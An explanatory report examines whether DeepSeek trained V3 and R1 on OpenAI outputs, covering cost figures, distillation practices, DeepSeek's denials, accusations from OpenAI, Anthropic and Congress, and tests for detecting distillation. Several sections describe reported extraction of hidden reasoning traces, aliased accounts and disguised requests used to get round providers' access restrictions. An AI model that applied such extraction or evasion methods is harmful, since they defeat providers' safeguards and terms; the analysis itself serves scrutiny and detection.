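# Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs, and would that undercut its low-cost claim?

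## The cost figure and the accusation of January 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in July 2023 with the fund's backing. The company releases its models' parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run the models, but it does not release the training data. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it came close to OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on tests of mathematics and programming.

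The two releases cast doubt on a common belief about what advanced AI costs. The Associated Press noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) that developers had spent billions of dollars on ChatGPT and its rivals. Technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in a sell-off on 27 January, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025).

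Within two days, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on television that there was substantial evidence of it. On this account, DeepSeek's models were cheap partly because OpenAI had already paid for some of what they learned.

### From base model to reasoner

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to answer questions. The later and much cheaper stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. They usually combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement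 learning, in which it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes the low cost to engineering. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation. Parts of the training used 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the longer numbers developers more often use. DeepSeek also wrote its own software to keep the chips computing while they exchanged data.

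R1 starts from the same base model. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A rule-based checker gave credit for a correct final answer and for the required layout, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for their question. This stage used no worked solutions. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

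R1-Zero's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that such a model writes before its answer, were hard to read, however, and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces, then applied reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest case, a developer sends the teacher many prompts and fine-tunes the student on the prompts and answers. This appeals to developers because the student picks up behaviour that somebody else paid to produce. AI companies hire people to write and rate answers so that their models learn to respond well, which is slow and expensive. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that a developer who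 trains on the outputs of a model like ChatGPT gets this step "for free". He called the practice very common among start-ups and academics. The Azerbaijani news agency Report carried the newspaper's story as *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025).

### Where $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the number of GPU hours by an hourly price. A GPU hour is one processor running for one hour, and the processor here is the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The figures for R1, in the lower half of the table, came out only later in 2025, in the supplement to *Nature*'s version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

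| Model | Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 | Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 | Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3** | **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1 | R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1** | **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

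Pretraining, which produced the base model, accounts for nearly 96 per cent of the V3 cost figure. Context extension, which trained the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, adds about 4 per cent, and post-training adds less than 0.2 per cent.

The GPU hours are consistent with the other details in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek gives 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. Spread over the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s, that is about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, which fits the statement that pretraining took less than two months. This agreement rules out an arithmetic error, but it doesn't replace an outside audit of the cluster.

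The dollar figure is less certain than the number of hours because it assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so $5.576 million is what the computing would have cost at that rate, not an amount that anyone paid. Each 50-cent change in the hourly price changes the total by about $1.4 million.

DeepSeek also said plainly that the figure covers only the "official training" of V3, not the earlier research or the trial runs in which the company tested architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure prices only chip time, it also excludes the researchers' salaries and the purchase of the hardware. It is a final-run cost, meaning the cost of computing time for the one run that produced the released model. How comparable that is to the billions that American companies spend strongly affects what the accusation could undermine.

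The R1 figure passes the same check. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, which gives 101,376 GPU hours, and for about 80 hours on R1, which gives 40,960. The supplement also gives the second period as "about 4 days", but four full days would be 96 hours and would add only about $16,000. The $294,000 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on an older type of chip, and the cost of training V3, the base model for R1. Pretraining and context extension for V3 cost $5.566 million, which brings the total for the final runs behind R1 to about $5.86 million.

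None of this was available in January 2025. The cost figure in the headlines at the time was for V3, but most of the excitement was about R1, and much of the commentary conflated the two.

### What each party alleged

Rumours that DeepSeek had used distillation began with the release of V3 in December, according to the Fortune report *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025). The more specific allegation concerns earlier events. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), and believed they might have links to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, alerted OpenAI.

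OpenAI sells access to its API, which software developers pay to send prompts through and receive outputs from. Bloomberg's word for the activity, "exfiltrating", suggests a break-in, but its sources described the possible impropriety as the use of the data, or an attempt to get round OpenAI's limits on how much of it a customer could obtain. Another unnamed person told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and had blocked them on suspicion of distillation. Microsoft declined to comment to either outlet. The evidence for its role therefore comes from anonymous sources who reported a belief about who was behind some accounts. Even if that belief was correct, it would not establish what DeepSeek did with the data.

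Sacks, the bluntest of the accusers, told Fox News on Tuesday 28 January that it was "possible" DeepSeek had stolen American intellectual property. He was much firmer on distillation, citing "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", as the channel reported in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He predicted that American companies would now try to prevent distillation, which would slow down "copycat models". But he did not hold that distillation explained everything, and in the same interview he credited DeepSeek with having "shown new ways for AI models to be efficient".

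OpenAI first replied to Sacks that companies in China "and others" were constantly trying to distill the models of leading American developers. It did not mention DeepSeek. It was more specific with the Financial Times, which reported on 29 January that OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected that DeepSeek was responsible.

Later that Wednesday, OpenAI named DeepSeek in a statement. A spokesperson told Axios that the company was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more (*OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*). Some headlines were stronger than the statement. Semafor's story, for example, was titled *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) but quoted the same hedged statement in full.

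OpenAI could examine its own API records, yet it made a weaker claim than Sacks, who isn't known to have had any such records of his own. Legal caution may explain some of the difference. Sacks may also have been repeating what OpenAI had told the White House, since Nolan took him to mean evidence that OpenAI held. If so, the two statements have the same source and don't corroborate each other.

Nobody published the evidence. OpenAI declined to give details to the Financial Times or Fortune, Sacks offered none on air, and Microsoft made no public comment. On 29 January the Associated Press reported that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed anything specific. Outsiders that week had no account names, data volumes, or dates more exact than "the fall", and did not know which DeepSeek model had supposedly benefited. DeepSeek did not respond to reporters during the Lunar New Year holiday and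 commented only later. OpenAI renewed the accusation in a 2026 memo to Congress.

### The terms of use

The alleged offence was a breach of contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), in effect from 11 December 2024, a user may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", extract output automatically, or get round rate limits. These terms cover individual users of services such as ChatGPT. The reported activity went through the API, which is covered by a separate agreement, so OpenAI's *Business Terms* is more relevant. It also bars customers from using output to develop competing AI models, and it adds a ban on "model extraction or stealing attacks", but it does not forbid automated collection through the API. The central charge is therefore the use of output to build a competitor. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 already contained the same ban, well before the autumn in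 question.

A court might not enforce such a ban. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model outputs, that copyright law may also defeat a contract claim meant to fill that gap, and that the terms cannot bind a third party who finds the outputs online. Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) also doubts the copyright claim, because OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the user, but considers the contract claim stronger.

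Others replied that OpenAI was in no position to complain because it had trained its own models on newspapers, books and websites without permission. Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell, called the complaint "ironic — or even hypocritical" in a statement to the Associated Press, and 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* mocked OpenAI for the same reason. The criticism may well be fair, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs.

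Two questions remain. The first is whether DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even if it did, that would not settle the second question, which is how much of the contrast between $5.576 million and the billions spent elsewhere would disappear.

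## What counts as distillation, and what DeepSeek has denied

Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs depends partly on what counts as training on them. "Distillation" covers several practices, and those who accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025 did not say which they meant. DeepSeek's later denials address only some of these practices.

### The practices behind the word

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google, who trained small networks to match the output probabilities of larger ones. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent. The second number is useful too, because it shows the student which wrong answer is a near miss. Training adjusts the student to reduce

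−Σ p(t) log q(t),

where p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student has only the teacher's text, p(t) is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, so the near misses disappear.

OpenAI's API mainly returned text. For some models it also returned probabilities, but only for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, while V3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's models also split text into tokens differently from V3. Together, these obstacles largely rule out distillation in its original form.

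Training on the teacher's answers requires only text. Ritwik Gupta called this practice very common, and OpenAI's terms clearly forbid it when the student is a competing model. If the teacher is a reasoning model, a developer may also want its reasoning traces, which give the student examples of how to check a step or abandon a bad approach.

A teacher model can also grade the student's own answers during reinforcement learning. None of the teacher's prose enters the student's training data, but a grade is still an output, so OpenAI's ban would seem to apply.

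Web contamination happens when a developer crawls the web and collects the teacher's outputs without prompting it. People have posted ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, so a web crawl picks up some of them.

Nobody disputes that DeepSeek has distilled its own R1 model. It used R1's outputs to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families and published the results.

### Why o1's hidden reasoning matters

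OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but did not show customers the model's raw reasoning traces. ChatGPT users saw a summary, and API customers received only the final answer. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for withholding the traces.

DeepSeek therefore could not simply have bought the traces it would have needed to copy o1's reasoning. Finished solutions are a poor substitute because they leave out hesitation and rechecking. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and the mathematics examples among them include that kind of reasoning and average about 6,100 tokens.

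DeepSeek could have collected o1's finished solutions, asked an ordinary model such as GPT-4o to reason step by step, or looked for prompts that made o1 reveal part of its reasoning trace. Only the last method would have yielded o1's own reasoning, so the boldest accusation, that R1 copied that reasoning, depends on the method that would have been hardest to use at scale.

### Where OpenAI's outputs could have entered

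AI-written text could have entered V3's pretraining data with the crawled web pages, or DeepSeek could have added it on purpose. Post-training, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, offered a more direct route. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek's earlier model V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. For mathematics, programming and logic, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to help train specialist models, which then produced the examples for V3.

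The only teachers DeepSeek names here are its own models. But the specialists' training also paired each problem with an "original response", and DeepSeek does not say who or what wrote it. V3 could also have learned from ChatGPT indirectly. If V2.5 had learned from ChatGPT's answers, V3 would have inherited some of what V2.5 learned.

DeepSeek trained **R1-Zero** by reinforcement learning alone, with a rule-based checker. OpenAI's outputs could have reached the model only through its base model or through the questions and their reference answers. Even reference answers from an OpenAI model would have taught it little about how to reason, because the checker used them only to mark final answers.

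DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero's training questions may be incomplete. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts, plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps and says this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. DeepSeek may have counted passes differently, or the list may omit some of the questions.

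DeepSeek calls R1's first fine-tuning, on a few thousand readable traces, the "cold start". Its account of where the traces came from has changed. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes an earlier version of the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek said it had explored several methods, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification". DeepSeek did not name the models there.

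The *Nature* supplement gives more detail. R1-Zero generated several traces for each question, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers and used V3 to tidy them up. Human annotators also rewrote some traces in a conversational style, and DeepSeek then used an unnamed language model to rewrite more that way for people to check.

The source of these traces matters even though there were so few. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports a score of 59.0 per cent on the 2024 mathematics competition after this fine-tuning, compared with R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6. A few thousand good traces can evidently bring out a great deal of ability in a strong base model. If the traces came from R1-Zero, as DeepSeek now says, that ability came from DeepSeek's own work.

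After a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the partly trained R1 answer many reasoning questions several times each. It kept about 600,000 correct answers, which made up most of the 800,000 examples. When a rule could not mark an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and some came from V3's fine-tuning data.

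Any OpenAI answers in V3's data could therefore have passed into R1. Their effect on R1's reasoning would probably have been small because, according to the supplement, general examples make up 22 per cent of the set but only about 6 per cent of its tokens.

In the final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek still used rules to score answers to reasoning questions. For the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, it added general questions and used separate reward models to score the answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, each of which V3 had judged four times, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek does not identify the model that wrote the safety answers or say who labelled them, so an outside model could have done either.

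### What DeepSeek said in *Nature*

DeepSeek's detailed response came in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper after peer review.

The *Nature* supplement covers V3's pretraining. DeepSeek writes that it used "plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data", meaning model-generated data. It concedes that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also says that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the "cooldown phase" of pretraining, and that all the data in this phase came from web crawling.

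Cooldown usually means the last part of pretraining, when developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model and often use their best data. DeepSeek does not define this phase for V3. It began shrinking the adjustments after 10 trillion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens and kept them at a tenth of their peak or less for the last 500 billion.

If DeepSeek used no synthetic data anywhere in pretraining, its denial about the cooldown is redundant, though a referee may have asked about that phase. The word "intentionally" is harder to interpret because DeepSeek noticed the OpenAI answers in its web data but does not say when, or whether it tried to remove them. Knowingly keeping such pages is different from never noticing them, though neither involves collecting answers from OpenAI's API.

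In exchanges with the referees, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story. The article opens with a broader claim, that R1's success "did not hinge on" training on rivals' output. The researchers' denial does not cover training on ordinary answers from those models, and the article's claim would still be true if DeepSeek had used some rival output that made little difference.

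| Practice | DeepSeek's position | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching output probabilities | No specific statement | Very little, since OpenAI's API did not supply full probabilities |
| Training on answers | Denied for V3's pretraining | V3's post-training, R1's general examples and the training of V2.5 |
| Training on reasoning traces | Denied for R1 | Which models DeepSeek prompted when it explored methods for the cold start |
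| Using the teacher as a grader | Names V3 as the judge of R1's answers | Whether an outside model also graded, for example for safety |
| Web contamination | Conceded for V3's base model | How much there was and how far it helped |
| Distilling its own models | Described openly | What those models had learned from others |

The largest gap in DeepSeek's two statements is that they don't cover the use of ordinary answers in post-training. Both could be true even if DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on answers bought through OpenAI's API. Doing so would clearly have violated OpenAI's terms. The gap is not evidence that DeepSeek did this, and its published recipe lists other sources for most of the data.

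The concession about web contamination is relevant even to R1-Zero. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that a model earns no reward and learns nothing if every attempt at a question is wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time. Science News adds that V3's base model may have guessed well partly because of the web data it learned from, which could have included OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek likewise says the mathematics and code in its pretraining data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions. But any company that crawled the web in those years would have collected similar text, so contamination gave DeepSeek no obvious advantage over other newcomers.

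### How convincing outsiders found the denial

In the *Nature* news story that Scientific American reprinted, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That standard is fair but not demanding here, because scientific papers rarely prove that their authors excluded something from their data. DeepSeek also released only samples of its training data, which cannot show what the rest contains.

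Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and another of the referees, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought DeepSeek probably did not need them, because other laboratories' attempts to replicate its method suggested that reinforcement learning was enough. This weakens the inference that R1 was too good to be DeepSeek's own work, but DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's examples without needing them.

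Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for describing its use of synthetic data but not for disclosing how it acquired its data overall, partly because DeepSeek had not fully explained what it used to get from V3 to R1. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher's essay about a critical commentary on the *Nature* paper, recommends mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits. An audit covering V3's post-training data and DeepSeek's API accounts could test the points that the denials leave open.

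### Silence before and since

DeepSeek's silence in January 2025 is weak evidence either way, because a guilty developer and an innocent one would both have had reason to say little. The accusers had published no details to rebut, and any statement might have mattered in a later lawsuit. DeepSeek also ignored requests for comment from Science News in late 2025, for an article mostly about how its models reason. By then it could have pointed to a published denial, so its silence looks more like habit than a response to this accusation.

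It is unclear whether DeepSeek has replied to the accusations made in 2026. OpenAI sent its memo to Congress in February. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A Reuters story published in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), identified the DeepSeek model as V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October. The *Nature* statements do not cover that accusation, because they concern V3 and R1, which DeepSeek had trained well over a year before Astra's release.

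## The evidence that DeepSeek used OpenAI outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of who uses their models, and both have described what they saw DeepSeek's staff doing. Outsiders cannot see these records, which might settle the question. Researchers have also looked for traces of OpenAI's models in DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which anyone can download and test, but the results have more than one explanation.

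### What the accusers say they saw

In its April 2025 findings on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China made the accusation that bears most directly on R1. After meeting American industry leaders, the committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied leading American models through distillation. It said DeepSeek's staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases.

OpenAI had also written to the committee, and went well beyond its cautious January statement. It said DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data. It also said some of R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled that of its own models. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek obtained some of the reasoning that OpenAI had tried to hide, and used OpenAI's models for tasks, such as grading, that DeepSeek's later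 denials do not cover.

But OpenAI did not say that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the extracted reasoning, only that such material can be used for that purpose. The committee published no records and relied on the companies for its conclusion, so its report does not corroborate their claims.

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026. In passages The News carried from Reuters, it described accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" that were getting around its access restrictions and hiding where their requests came from. It also said it knew employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". OpenAI's wording here is much firmer than "reviewing indications", and it now alleges a purpose. The quoted sentences don't include the number of accounts or requests.

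The memo mostly concerns later models. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) links the activity it describes to the next generation of R1. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, places the activity in the year before the memo.

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which concerns its own model, Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and said it had used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, or to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

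The requests for reasoning and grading that Anthropic reported from its own logs match what OpenAI had described in 2025. This is the closest thing to corroboration in the public record. The two accounts may not be fully independent, since Anthropic said industry partners had confirmed some of its attributions. Anthropic also gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not name the DeepSeek model that benefited.

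The newest accusation, about GPT-6 Astra, comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026, as The Information noted, so DeepSeek had about six weeks to use it before launching V4.1-Flash 1017. That suggests any use of Astra's outputs was in post-training.

| Accusation | Teacher | DeepSeek model | Period | Reported scale |
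|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, April 2025 | Leading American models, including OpenAI's | R1 | Apparently before R1's release | Dozens of accounts |
| OpenAI's memo, February 2026 | OpenAI's and other American models | Successor to R1 | Mainly the preceding year | "Ongoing efforts" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude | Not named | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| The Information, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | V4.1-Flash 1017 | September and October 2026 | Heavy reliance |

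None of the accusers released logs that an outsider could check. The later accusations are also weak evidence about the models behind the cost claim. A company that distilled its rivals' models in 2025 and 2026 is more likely to have done so in 2024, but outputs collected after January 2025 cannot have gone into V3 or the original R1.

Commentators have often blurred this distinction. An article in Just Security cites the February 2026 disclosures to argue that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, but such data need not come from OpenAI.

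Helen Toner made a more careful claim in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, found "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distill American models. Her claim was about the industry, not R1, and drew on disclosures that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published in 2026.

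Anthropic's figures suggest that DeepSeek was a fairly small user of Claude. It accounted for less than 1 per cent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million, more than 20 times DeepSeek's figure, and MiniMax for 13 million. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. The nearest thing to a count of DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models before R1 is still the committee's "dozens" of accounts.

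### V3's name and style

Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. The name a language model gives for itself depends on its training. V3 could have picked up the wrong name from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, or from ChatGPT text on web pages in its training data.

In January 2025, Lee, Zhou and colleagues at several Chinese institutions measured this kind of confusion in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They began with 50 prompts about matters such as a model's developer, location and technology, which a program then repeatedly rewrote to draw out contradictions. Under the strict criterion, an answer counted only if the model identified itself as another known model. V3 did this at a rate of 0.25 and R1 at 0.29.

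The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288. Meta had good legal reasons not to train on a competitor's outputs deliberately, so the score more likely came from OpenAI outputs in text collected from the web. Such text could have produced the same sign in V3.

The comparison is not quite fair to Meta, however, because Lee and colleagues tested V3 after post-training. The post-trained Llama scored only 0.082, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B fell from 0.211 as a base model to 0.000 after post-training. Post-training can evidently remove the confusion, but it did not in V3's case. Either DeepSeek made little effort to teach V3 its own name, or the post-training data contained other models' answers, and the score cannot show which.

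The rate also doesn't isolate OpenAI's influence, since a model that called itself Claude would score just as highly. Many of the prompts may have steered the answers. When Lee and colleagues counted only cases in which the answer contained identity-related keywords and the prompt did not, V3's rate fell to 0.07.

The same researchers compared models' answers with GPT-4o's on general, mathematical and instruction-following prompts. A language model rated each pair of answers from 1 to 5 for similarity of style, logic and content. The researchers also measured how much the answers overlapped in their pairs of adjacent words.

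| Model | Rated similarity to GPT-4o | Overlap in word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 4.141 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.240 | 0.269 |

V3's answers are rated almost as similar to GPT-4o's as those of an earlier version of GPT-4o, and more similar than those of Phi-4, which Microsoft openly trained on text from OpenAI's models. But when similarity is measured by word pairs, V3 scores barely above Llama and far below Phi-4. Its answers resemble GPT-4o's more in approach and presentation than in wording.

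Training on GPT-4o's answers could explain that pattern, but so could web contamination or annotators who liked the same sort of answer. Lee and colleagues showed that the rating rises when a model is a more thorough copy. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, and its rating on one set of prompts rose from 3.554 after one pass to 4.222 after three. This result does not show that a high rating requires copying.

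### A test that compares two generations

Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a student's ease with a teacher's answers proves little. In July 2026, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried to correct for this by bringing in an earlier model from the student's family. Their test works as follows:

1. Put a set of questions to several candidate teachers and collect the answers.
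2. Calculate the probability that the student gives to each token of an answer. The average of −log(probability) is the student's loss, which is low when the student predicts the text well.
3. Calculate the loss of the earlier model, called the reference, on the same answer.
4. Subtract the student's loss from the reference's loss.
5. Average the differences for each candidate. The candidate with the highest average is the likeliest teacher.

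If the reference has a loss of 1.1 on a teacher's answers and the student has a loss of 0.8, the score is 0.3, which means the student has become better at predicting that teacher's answers. If both models have the same loss, the score is zero.

The researchers first trained small student models on the answers of known teacher models. They kept only the 19 students that improved on their starting models, and the test identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven models that others had trained on R1's outputs. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

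When the researchers tested R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. QwQ-32B-Preview is a reasoning model that Alibaba released in November 2024 with its reasoning visible. Its high ranking complicates the case against DeepSeek, because R1 may have learned from QwQ, or the test may have detected a style that reasoning models share.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 use symbols outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters, unusually often, and a second test relies on this habit. Rawat and colleagues scored o1's answers twice, once as written and once with those symbols replaced by codes. If a student has picked up o1's habits, the replacement should make the text harder for it to predict, relative to the reference. This gap was +0.057 to +0.073 for four students the researchers had trained on o1's outputs, −0.073 to +0.037 for models with no expected link to o1, and +0.937 for R1.

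That gap is about 13 to 16 times the gap in models that were certainly trained on o1's outputs, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Heavier training on o1 might explain some of the difference, since those models saw only 1,000 questions. The choice of reference model is another likely cause. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was +0.32 with a close relative as the reference and +0.83 with the much older GPT-2 XL.

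R1's reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older base model. In a separate check, the test identified one teacher correctly 100 per cent of the time with a post-trained reference, but never with a base model. V3's base model would be a more informative reference for R1, because it would isolate what R1 learned in post-training. The current test also picks up whatever DeepSeek's models learned from newer web pages.

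The method is also weak when a teacher's reasoning is hidden, as o1's is. When the researchers gave the test only R1's final answers, it identified none of R1's known students. This weakness should have lowered o1's rank as a possible teacher of R1, so its high rank may be some evidence that R1 learned from it. But the validation assumed a single teacher and a final stage of fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages and used V3 to clean up some of the reasoning traces. Rawat and colleagues do not know whether their test would identify the model that first wrote such text or the one that rewrote it.

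Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than picking the best match. To decide this, the researchers required the top candidate to lead the second by a minimum margin. When they set that margin without using any students of a particular teacher, and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

Rawat and colleagues call the R1 result preliminary and describe the character test as a cue rather than proof. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research through gifts. This is a reason for others to repeat the work, which they can do using the published code.

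### Large-scale use, minor use or contamination

Web contamination alone could account for most of what researchers have found in the models. It explains how V3 could call itself ChatGPT, and it may explain the resemblance to GPT-4o. It could also have contributed to R1's result, because the reference model was old.

Contamination does not explain the accounts. If OpenAI's outputs reached DeepSeek's training data only through contamination, then either OpenAI and Microsoft were wrong about who was behind the accounts, or DeepSeek used the outputs it collected for something other than training. Developers do query rivals' models to compare results, and DeepSeek published such comparisons for both V3 and R1. But OpenAI told the committee it had found training data being reworked, which benchmarking does not involve.

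The evidence is consistent with deliberate large-scale use, but everything published can also be explained without it. The model tests do not measure how much OpenAI text DeepSeek used, and "dozens" of accounts could have produced very different amounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 700 exchanges per account. At that rate, 50 accounts would have yielded 35,000 exchanges, equal to about 2 per cent of the 1.5 million examples in V3's fine-tuning. Moonshot obtained 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, and at that rate 50 accounts would have yielded at least 170,000, equal to 11 per cent.

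Minor or partial use fits the accounts best, without assuming a volume that nobody has documented. DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models to grade answers, clean data and supply some examples while producing most of its reasoning data itself, as its papers describe. This explanation still depends heavily on the word of OpenAI, a competitor that has kept its records private. Even minor use could have helped DeepSeek substantially, since a few thousand well-chosen reasoning traces were enough to improve V3's base model greatly.

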